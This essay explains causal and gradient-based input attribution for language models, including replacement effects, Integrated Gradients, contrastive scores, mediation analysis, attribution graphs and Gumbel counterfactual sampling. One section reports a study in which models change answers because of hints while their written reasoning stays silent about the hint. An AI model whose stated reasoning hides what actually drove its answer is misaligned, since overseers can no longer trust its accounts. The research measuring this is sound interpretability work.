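# Causal and gradient-based attribution of input tokens in language generation

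## What do causal and gradient attribution each measure?

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) opens with an example in which the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". More than one word of the prompt could reasonably explain this output. "Dog" is an obvious candidate because dogs bark, "stop" suggests that something unwelcome is happening, and "from" is followed here by a verb ending in "-ing". Input attribution tries to measure how much each piece of the input contributed to a chosen output, and gives each piece a number.

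Attribution scores have practical uses. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that a safety researcher who finds that a model has written something harmful needs to know which part of the prompt triggered it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that detects diagnoses in doctors' notes and relies heavily on formatting markers. Hospitals differ in how they format notes and how often they see the condition, so formatting that helps the model in training misleads it at a new hospital.

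There are two main ways to compute attribution scores. A causal method changes a word, runs the model again and records how the output changes. A gradient method leaves the text unchanged and computes how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the model's numerical representation of each word. Both kinds of score can be displayed as a heat map over the prompt, but they measure different things.

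Causal and gradient methods are also used for two related problems, component attribution and data attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares both with feature attribution. Feature attribution identifies which parts of the input influenced the output, here the word "dog". Component attribution identifies which internal parts of the network, such as a single neuron or layer, produced "barking". Data attribution identifies which training examples, perhaps some stories about noisy dogs, gave the model this habit. The techniques overlap heavily, and Zhang and colleagues think the fields should learn from one another. But one kind of attribution can't replace another. Knowing that "dog" mattered doesn't show how the network processed it, and rerunning a trained model on new prompts won't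 reveal which documents shaped it.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be split into several. We can treat the example prompt as six tokens.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, in a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this table as a matrix with $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The table does not change after training, so "dog" enters the network as the same vector in every prompt. The rows are the only points in the embedding space that correspond to actual tokens, which will matter for gradients.

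The network then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers and produces one number, a logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If $\ell[v]$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell[v]}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell[u]}}.$$

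Suppose the vocabulary held only "barking", "crying" and "walking", with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the log-probability of "barking" would be the natural logarithm of 0.84, about −0.17. If a change to the prompt raised the logit of "crying" to 4 and left the other two the same, the probability of "barking" would drop to 0.49 and its log-probability to −0.72. The change would therefore have a sizeable effect if we were explaining the log-probability of "barking", but none if we were explaining its logit.

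So an attribution needs a score, a single quantity to explain, before it can begin. The logit or log-probability of one token is a common choice. For a longer piece of text there is a natural extension, because these models write autoregressively, which means one token at a time. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again on the longer sequence. The log-probability of a whole continuation $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a sum over steps:

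$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its score. In the formula, the tokens already written (the generated prefix) are also inputs at every later step. When the model generates "at" after "barking", "barking" is an input just as "dog" is.

### Two vocabularies for cause and effect

Saying that "dog" caused "barking" makes a claim about what would have happened with a different word. Statisticians have two established ways of writing such claims, and attribution research borrows from both. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain both using the example of a job-training programme. Let $A = 1$ if a person enrols and $A = 0$ if not, and let $Y$ be how well they do in the job market afterwards.

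The first vocabulary is that of potential outcomes. Each person has two, $Y(1)$ with the training and $Y(0)$ without it, and the effect of the training on that person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a person either enrolled or did not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually estimate an average effect over many people instead of the effect on each individual.

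Even the average effect is hard to estimate, because people who enrol may be better educated or more motivated and might have found work anyway. Simply comparing them with people who did not enrol would attribute the effects of these differences to the programme. Random assignment removes this problem. Without it, researchers have to assume that they have measured every factor that affects both enrolment and employment.

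The second vocabulary, the structural causal model, describes the machinery that produces the outcomes. It has background variables that come from outside the model, further variables that the model determines, and a function for each of the latter. With $L$ for education and motivation, and $\varepsilon_L$, $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ for background factors, the job-training example becomes

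$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad A = f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y).$$

An intervention changes these equations. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(A = 1)$ means that the constant 1 replaces the function that normally determines $A$, while everything else stays the same. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines the counterfactual outcome as the value of $Y$ in the altered model, with the background variables unchanged. This definition connects the two vocabularies, because the potential outcome $Y(1)$ is $f_Y(L, 1, \varepsilon_Y)$, the result of the last equation with enrolment set to 1.

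The surgery assumes that the remaining equations stay the same when someone intervenes on one of them. Wang and colleagues note that this does not always hold. For example, a patient who knows that treatment has begun may start to behave differently, which changes $f_Y$.

### A model that can be rerun

A trained language model with fixed weights is a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the parts correspond. The input text corresponds to the background variables, the internal activations and logits are the variables determined within the model, and the layers are the functions that compute them. To intervene, a researcher sets some part of the network to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

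Most of the difficulties of the job-training case disappear here. The network contains no hidden randomness. Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine the output. (The model draws its next token at random from the probabilities, but the score of a given continuation does not depend on the draw.) The functions are code and stored weights, which do not change because someone is experimenting on them. A researcher can also observe both outcomes, by running the model on "Can you stop the dog from", recording the log-probability of "barking", then replacing "dog" with "cat" and running it again. If the first run gives −1 and the second −4, the swap has lowered the score by 3. This is a replacement effect, the change in the score when one token replaces another and the rest of the input stays the same. It is an effect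 on an individual case, which social scientists cannot observe.

The rerun keeps all the other words the same, so no other difference between the prompts can affect the comparison. In a log of old prompts, however, those that mention dogs differ from the others in many ways, just as people who enrol in training differ from people who don't.

The do-notation fits generated tokens better than prompt tokens. If the prompt counts as background, no equation determines "dog", so the do-operator has nothing to delete, and swapping the word just means running the same model in a different context. For a token in the generated prefix, the researcher overrides the model's own earlier computation, which would normally have determined that token. In both cases, the researcher sets the token to a chosen value and reruns the model.

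Such a result depends on the replacement, so "baby" or a blank might have given a quite different number from "cat". It is also a fact about the model, not about dogs. McGrath and colleagues note that treating a network as a causal model does not mean the network has learned how causes work in the world.

### The slope of the score

With the network fixed, the score $S$ is a function of the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_6$ of the six tokens. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the embedding of "dog" is a list of $d$ slopes, one for each number in that embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed.

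Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient at "dog" were (0.5, −0.2). Raising the first number by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.005, and raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.002. Real embeddings have far more numbers, each with its own slope, so a gradient method also needs a rule for reducing these slopes to one number per token. Methods use different rules, and some, such as Integrated Gradients, average the slopes over many points instead of using the slopes at a single point.

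The gradient describes how the score responds to very small changes in the embedding of "dog". A vector 0.01 away from "dog" very likely matches no row in the embedding table, so no one can type it into a prompt. The same is true of most points between one word and another, which may not correspond to real words, as the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* warn. Replacing "dog" with "cat" is a larger change, and the score may level off or reverse direction over that distance.

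*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) traces systematic gradient attribution back to image classifiers, where researchers computed the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel. The technique makes more immediate sense for images than for text, because a picture with one very slightly brighter pixel is still a picture, and text has no equivalent small change.

Gradients measure a kind of causal effect. Overwriting the embedding of "dog" with a slightly different vector and running the model is a valid intervention on the network. The gradient gives the effect of that intervention, per unit of change, as the change shrinks to zero. But knowing this effect may not help much with the original question, which was about words.

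### What each one costs

Replacement effects answer the question directly, but measuring them can take many runs of the model, which is the main reason people use slopes. Testing each token once takes one run on the original text and one more for every token. Six tokens need only seven runs, but a prompt of 5,000 tokens needs 5,001, and trying ten replacements per token raises that to 50,001. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, deletes tokens in groups to reduce the number of runs.

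Single swaps can also miss effects that words have only in combination. Each token can be present or absent, so checking every combination of $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ runs, which is more than a million for 20 tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count for the internal components of a network.

Gradient attribution avoids this growth. After one ordinary forward pass, a backward pass starts at the score and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. The tokens share nearly all of that work, so the backward pass computes the slopes for every embedding at once. In the simplest case, the method needs one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens the prompt has, though each pass takes more computation when the prompt is longer.

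Causal attribution measures a token's effect on the output directly but may require too much computation, while gradient attribution requires little computation but may not track that effect. Yin and Neubig describe erasure, a form of ablation in which the researcher blanks out a token, as measuring the change in the output, and gradients as approximating that change. Arora and colleagues raise the same concern about model components, since gradient methods can in practice fail to identify the ones that have a causal effect.

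### Faithful and plausible explanations

People generally can't spot a bad attribution by looking at it, which makes the low-compute calculation more of a worry. If a heat map of the example prompt showed "dog" in bright red, most readers would accept it because they know that dogs bark. But the model may have produced "barking" mostly because of other words.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. For input attribution, the most important part of faithfulness is whether the scores reflect what the output depends on.

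Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations help users but have nothing to do with how the model decided. The system highlights random content words when the underlying model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer. The system would therefore pass a test of whether its explanations help people. In a higher-stakes example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A persuasive but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

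Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to rely on proxies instead, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, since an explanation loses something by simplifying what it explains. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

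## Which output, and which path to it, is being explained?

Judging whether attribution scores are faithful requires knowing what they should explain. This is usually clear for a classifier, which gives one answer per input. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token of its answer, so "the output" can mean several things.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen gives the example of a model asked to translate "The dog is black" into French, which writes "Le chien est noir". Suppose each French word is one token. Which tokens explain "noir" depends on what we want to know. The generated prefix "Le chien est" is a good answer if we want to know how the model predicted its next token, because an adjective is likely to follow those words. But if we want to know where the meaning of "noir" came from, the answer should be "black". Nguyen obtained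 both answers from the same model, text and attribution method by changing only how the method treated the prefix.

A researcher could ask at least four questions about this translation:

| Question | Score | What stays fixed | Tokens that can receive attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led the model to write "noir" next? | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words led to "noir", given the text so far? | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt |
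| Which prompt words support the whole translation? | Sum of the log-probabilities of all four words | "Le chien est noir" | Prompt |
| How does the prompt affect what the model writes? | A property of newly written answers, such as how often they contain "noir" | Nothing | Prompt |

The third question can be answered without generating new text. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, scores a stored response given the original prompt, scores it again with chosen prompt tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens. For the fourth question, the model has to write a new answer after every change to the prompt, and chance affects what it writes.

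### The attribution contract

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a contract stating five choices, abbreviated SCOPE. These are the score, the conditioning (what stays fixed), the output (the token or text being explained), the process (how the model generates text), and the eligible features (the tokens that can receive attribution).

A fixed token keeps its real value in the input, so it still affects the prediction, but the attribution method never varies it. Researchers can also fix decisions inside the network, such as which parts process each token. The generation process matters too, because some models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or noisy sequence and refines it over many passes. Researchers can ask in which pass the model settled on "Paris" as the capital of France, even though there is no "next token" to explain.

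To test how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran the open model OLMoE on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, with answers of up to 16 tokens. Attribution scores came from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from blank embeddings to the real ones. When every token could receive attribution, the generated prefix received an average of 29% of the total, measured by absolute value. The question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to a contentless marker at the start of the text.

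A reader who took this map as a guide to the prompt would commit what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model makes up a fact while summarising a document, and attribution for the made-up word falls mostly on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The document may still have contributed to the error, because the model wrote those preceding words in response to it and the map covers only the last step. To find the responsible passage, an analyst should hold the summary so far fixed and attribute the word to the document alone.

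Holding the prefix fixed removes it from the attribution map and, in Nguyen's experiment, also reordered the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63 (1 would mean identical rankings), and only about half of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same. When every token is eligible, Integrated Gradients blanks out the prompt and prefix together, so it measures many of the prompt's gradients with the prefix partly blanked out. Fixing the prefix keeps it intact for all of these measurements.

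The choice of score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same tokens by their logit, log-probability and probability, and the rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. This may seem odd, since a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. The slopes are related by

$$\nabla \log P(v) = \nabla \ell[v] - \sum_u P(u)\,\nabla \ell[u], \qquad \nabla P(v) = P(v)\,\nabla \log P(v).$$

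The slope of the log-probability is the slope of the token's logit minus the average slope of all the logits, so a prompt word that raises every logit equally gets zero attribution. The slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability times $P(v)$. This factor is the same for every prompt word, so it can't change their ranking at any single point. But $P(v)$ changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so points where $P(v)$ is high get more weight.

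These figures come from one attribution method applied to short factual answers, and the prefix's share could be quite different in a long essay. They do show that two attribution maps of the same answer can disagree even when neither contains an error.

### Why this token rather than that one?

A single token can also be a poor target. Ferrando and colleagues point out that tokens with similar meanings compete for probability. If a change to the prompt makes "yapping" more likely, "barking" may become less likely even though the model still predicts that the dog is making noise.

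Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model chose a target token instead of a particular alternative, which they call the foil. The score is the difference between the two logits. This is also the difference between the log-probabilities, because the softmax divides both by the same total:

$$\log P(w) - \log P(o) = \ell[w] - \ell[o].$$

In the earlier example with logits of 4 for "barking", 2 for "crying" and 1 for "walking", the score for "barking" rather than "crying" is 2. If a new prompt raises the logit of "crying" to 4, this score falls to 0, while the score for "barking" rather than "walking" stays at 3. The foil also determines which prompt words can matter. A verb that follows "from" must end in "-ing", so "from" should do little to explain "barking" rather than "crying", but it may do a lot to explain "barking" rather than "bark".

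*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) shows that when a method splits a logit into one contribution per input token, a token's contrastive contribution is its contribution to the target logit minus its contribution to the foil logit. Gradient methods that report the length of a gradient vector have to subtract the foil's gradient from the target's before taking the length, because two gradients can have the same length but point in different directions.

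Contrastive scores are particularly useful for studying mistakes, where there is an obvious alternative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the logit difference between a wrong token and a plausible replacement to analyse benchmark failures. The result explains a preference between two tokens, so it leaves out anything in the prompt that favours both equally.

### Direct and indirect effects

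Holding the generated prefix fixed can hide the influence of a prompt token. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 apples, buys 2 more and then doubles her stock. The model writes "3 + 2 = 5, and 5 × 2 =" and then "10". If a researcher changes the 3 in the prompt to a 4 but leaves the working alone, the model may still write "10", because its input still contains "5 × 2". The 3 would then seem not to matter, even though the model should arrive at 12 if it redoes the working.

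Causal mediation analysis separates these two routes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain it with a drug that acts on an illness but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness. Aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect on the illness occurs through it. In the apple problem, the mediator is the written working.

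Let $S(x, m)$ be the score of the original answer, "10", after prompt $x$ and working $m$. Let $x'$ be the changed prompt and $m'$ the working that the model writes after it. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= S(x', m') - S(x, m),\\
\text{direct effect} &= S(x', m) - S(x, m),\\
\text{indirect effect} &= S(x, m') - S(x, m).
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is measured by changing the prompt while keeping the old working, and the indirect effect by keeping the old prompt while substituting the new working. Vig and colleagues applied the same idea to components inside GPT-2. Changing "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to about 13. To measure how much of this change went through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

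These direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose the log-probability of "10" is −0.1 with the original prompt and working, −0.3 with only the prompt changed, −2 with only the working changed, and −5 with both changed. The direct effect is −0.2 and the indirect effect is −1.9, but the total is −4.9. Either the original prompt or the original working is enough to give "10" some support, which disappears only when both change. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) defines the indirect effect using the changed prompt, as $S(x', m') - S(x', m)$. That makes it −4.7 here, so the two effects add up exactly to the total. Vig and colleagues found that the total in GPT-2 was close to the sum even under the first definition, which surprised them because the model is not linear.

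The quantity $S(x', m)$ is hard to estimate in medicine because it describes patients who took the drug but used only as much aspirin as they would have used without it. Researchers can't observe this combination, so they need strong assumptions to estimate it. With a language model, they can paste the old working after the new prompt and run the model, but the pasted text may not fit. For example, "3 + 2 = 5" looks like a mistake after a prompt with 4 apples, and the model may react to that.

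### Hints that act through the reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used these definitions to study chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint towards an answer that the model had not originally chosen. The hint was either a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, the answer itself in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the answer. They focused on cases where the hint changed the model's answer but the model did not mention the hint in its reasoning. Other researchers often call such reasoning unfaithful.

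Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects of a hint as changes in the probability of the hinted answer. For the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint and supplied the reasoning the model had written with it.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the reasoning passed on some of the hint's influence although the text did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The balance also depended on the hint, with metadata acting mostly directly and black squares acting mostly through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model can copy an answer from the metadata, whereas it uses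 the subtler squares while working towards an answer.

In Qwen 3 32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, the metadata hint instead had negative indirect effects. That is, the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

The claim that the reasoning was silent about the hint is less well supported than the claim that it had an effect. The language model that judged whether each text mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the supposedly silent reasoning may have discussed the hint openly. Two of the paper's other tests still gave the same findings when limited to texts without any of the hint's words.

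### Tracing influence through generated text

Mediation analysis splits an effect between two paths, but a prompt can affect a long response through many. For example, a prompt sentence may affect the first generated sentence, which affects the third, which affects the final answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that adds up the influence along all such paths.

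CAGE starts with any ordinary attribution method and applies it to each generated token or sentence in turn, with all the preceding text eligible. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total, so each generated sentence has incoming shares that sum to 1. Suppose there are two prompt sentences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, followed by two generated ones, $g_1$ and $g_2$, with these shares:

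| Sentence explained | From $p_1$ | From $p_2$ | From $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A method that keeps only the direct scores for $g_2$ would rank prompt sentence $p_2$ (0.3) above $p_1$ (0.1). CAGE also divides the 0.6 assigned to $g_1$ between the two prompt sentences, in proportion to their shares in the attribution of $g_1$. The score for $p_1$ becomes $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ and the score for $p_2$ becomes $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$, so the ranking reverses.

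For longer texts, the same calculation takes one matrix equation. If $A$ holds all the direct shares, with a row for each sentence explained and zeros in the rows for the prompt, then

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

holds the totals. The matrix $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the text.

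Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, using four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and five attribution methods. They measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. On Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for a method that blanks out sentences, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 for Integrated Gradients. This measure assumes that all relevant sentences matter equally, but CAGE also did better in all 80 main comparisons based on deleting highly ranked sentences, by 11 to 16% on average.

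CAGE computes its shares by multiplying local scores, which assumes that influence combines linearly. It never has the model redo its reasoning on a changed prompt, so the shares are not indirect effects in the sense of mediation analysis. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it could not represent what happened with Qwen 3 32B, where the reasoning worked against the hint. And because every row sums to 1, a comma that the model would have written after almost any prompt passes back as much influence as a crucial number. Walker and Ewetz defend discarding negative scores and normalizing rows on practical grounds, because signed scores can cancel or oscillate as they spread through the graph and results got worse without these restrictions.

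Related methods apply the idea to other kinds of text. *Tracing the Evidence* sums paths of every length through the reasoning of models that take images, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces attributions back through earlier turns of a conversation.

### New text and new randomness

When a model answers an edited prompt, its answer can differ from the original both because of the edit and because the sampler, which picks each token from the model's probabilities, has made new random choices.

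Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe a model that writes "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue, it may write "Thanks for asking." The change of colour may not have caused this, because the model might also have written it after "blue" if the sampler had made different random choices. If the sampler reused its original random choices, the model might continue with "It is the color of lavender."

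Rerunning the model many times on the changed input, with new randomness each time, gives an interventional distribution, which is the range of answers the model produces for that input. Rerunning it once with the original randomness gives a counterfactual, which is what the model would have written on the original occasion if the input had been different.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses an artificial example to show how much this can matter. A system takes four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third steps have no effect. The second retrieves a value at random, the fourth copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the result is the average of the second and fourth. In one run both are 1, so the result is 1. Redrawing the first step and letting the rest run with new randomness gives an expected result of 0.5, an apparent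 effect of −0.5 from a step that does nothing. Redrawing the second step, which does affect the result, also gives −0.5.

With the original randomness, the first step has an effect of exactly 0 and the second still has an effect of −0.5, half of it direct and half through the fourth step. But a step can matter even when its total effect is 0. In about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the retrieved value. The second step's effect through the fourth then cancels its direct effect, which has a size of 0.25, leaving a total effect of 0.

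### Replaying the same noise

To repeat the sampler's random choices for a different prompt, we need to keep the randomness separate from the probabilities, which the Gumbel-max trick does. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds the noise to the token's logit and picks the token with the largest sum.

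This gives each token exactly its softmax probability. For token $i$ to win with a sum of $z$, every other sum must be below $z$. Writing $Z = \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$ and adding up over all values of $z$,

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell_i - z} \prod_j \exp\!\left(-e^{\ell_j - z}\right) dz = e^{\ell_i}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z} e^{-Z e^{-z}}\, dz = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{Z}.$$

This example reuses the three-word vocabulary, with noise values of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The table adds made-up logits for two other prompts, in which "puppy" or "baby" replaces "dog".

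| Token | Noise | Logit, "dog" | Sum | Logit, "puppy" | Sum | Logit, "baby" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 0.6 | 4 | **4.6** | 3 | **3.6** | 1 | 1.6 |
| crying | 0.3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | **4.3** |
| walking | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 |

Given "dog", the model writes "barking". With the same sampling noise, it still writes "barking" for "puppy" but writes "crying" for "baby". If the noise were drawn again, the model would write "barking" for "puppy" 57% of the time, "crying" 35% and "walking" 8%. For a longer text, the sampler uses a separate set of noise values at each position.

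Often nobody has recorded the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw noise that is consistent with an existing text. Suppose we know only that the model wrote "barking" after the "dog" prompt. We first draw the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\ln(e^4 + e^2 + e^1) \approx 4.17$. We then draw the sums for "crying" and "walking" from Gumbel distributions shifted by their own logits, 2 and 1, but cut off at the winning sum. If the three sums are 4.6, 2.3 and 0.8, subtracting the logits gives the noise in the table. Repeating the procedure gives different noise that also leads to "barking", and therefore a range of counterfactuals.

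Reusing the original noise tends to keep the text close to the original. Under the Gumbel-max rule, a new token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. Chatzi and colleagues changed one word in each of 2,000 answers from Llama 3 8B, at two different places, and regenerated what followed. Texts regenerated with the original noise stayed closer to the original answers than those regenerated with new noise. In one story, they renamed Captain Lyra as Captain Maeve. With new noise, the plot diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the opening sentences stayed the same, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everything. The name affected the plot, and a comparison with new noise could not have separated that effect from chance.

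Setting the same random seed is not enough to replay the noise if the change adds or removes a token, because every later position then gets different noise. The model's own calculations may also vary slightly with the load on the server. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no random sampling, produced 80 different texts. The differences disappeared once the engineers used code whose results did not depend on how the server grouped requests.

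A deeper objection is that the Gumbel-max rule is only one way to produce the right probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to each of two prompts. With the same noise, one rule might always give both prompts the same answer, while another might always give them opposite answers. No number of runs with new noise could tell these rules apart. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that their choice of rule is partly a convention, taken from older models of how people make decisions.

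Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues instead that if we treat sampling as truly random, the original answer carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced, so we should just run the new prompt. Beckers also argues that replayed noise is a poor fit for explanation, because people seeking an explanation often want a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer, and the Gumbel-max rule favours answers that stay the same. Replayed noise is still useful for studying one particular transcript, if the system used that sampler and someone kept the noise. For the more common question of how a prompt word affects what a model tends to write, it is enough to run the model many times with new noise.

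## How do causal frameworks define the words that drive an output?

After choosing a score and deciding what to hold fixed, a researcher can rerun the model to get the score for any version of the prompt. The researcher then needs a rule to turn these scores into a number for each word. Causal theory offers several rules, which can give different numbers for the same model and prompt because they measure different things.

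Two made-up scores make the differences easier to see. Each depends on two words, with $x_i = 1$ if word $i$ is in the prompt and $x_i = 0$ if a neutral blank has taken its place:

$$S_{\text{either}} = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad S_{\text{both}} = x_1 x_2.$$

$S_{\text{either}}$ fits a prompt that mentions a meeting's date twice, where either mention is enough for the model to give it. $S_{\text{both}}$ fits "The English word 'dog' translates to the German", where the model needs both "dog" and "German" to continue with "Hund". The real prompt contains both words, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

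| Words in the prompt | $S_{\text{either}}$ | $S_{\text{both}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The "Hund" example comes from *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026), which shows that small pieces of a neural network can compute both patterns. A unit that outputs $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives 1 only when both words are present, and subtracting it from $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ gives $S_{\text{either}}$. But Pietsch's main subject is how models learn causal structure from text. Scientists often find causes by the method of difference, in which they change one circumstance, keep the others the same and check whether the result changes. Pietsch argues that training follows a similar logic, since a model is trained on a huge variety of word sequences and learns which differences between them affect the next word. This argument is philosophical, and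 Pietsch does not measure how any word in a prompt affects a trained model. In input attribution, a researcher can apply the method of difference directly to a trained model.

### One replacement in one prompt

The most direct rule is the replacement effect. If $x_i'$ is the replacement for word $i$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i(x_i') = S(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_n) - S(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n).$$

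Removing one word lowers $S_{\text{both}}$ by 1 but leaves $S_{\text{either}}$ unchanged. Removing both words lowers each score by 1. The effects of removing each word separately therefore add up to 0 for $S_{\text{either}}$ and −2 for $S_{\text{both}}$, although the joint effect is −1 in both cases.

Removing the two mentions of the date one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Adding words to the baseline gives the opposite impression, because the first word added raises $S_{\text{either}}$ by 1 and $S_{\text{both}}$ by 0. Removal tests whether the output needs a word given the rest of the prompt, while insertion into a blank prompt tests whether the word is enough by itself.

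### Averaging over many inputs

A replacement effect could be peculiar to one prompt. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use an average instead. Their average causal effect of setting feature $i$ to the value $\alpha$ is

$$\text{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \mathbb{E}_{\alpha'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid do(x_i = \alpha')]\,\big].$$

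The first term is the average score when the researcher sets the feature to $\alpha$ and the other features vary as they do in the data. The second term is the baseline, which averages the same quantity over every value the feature could take, treating all values as equally likely unless the researcher knows their distribution. If the feature makes no difference on average, the two terms are equal and the effect is 0.

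Suppose each toy word appears in half of all prompts, independently of the other. $S_{\text{either}}$ is always 1 when the first word is present and averages 1/2 when it is absent, so the baseline is 3/4 and the effect of including the word is 1/4. $S_{\text{both}}$ averages 1/2 when the first word is present and 0 when it is absent, so the baseline is 1/4 and the effect is again 1/4. The average causal effect therefore can't distinguish a word that duplicates another from a word that has an effect only alongside another.

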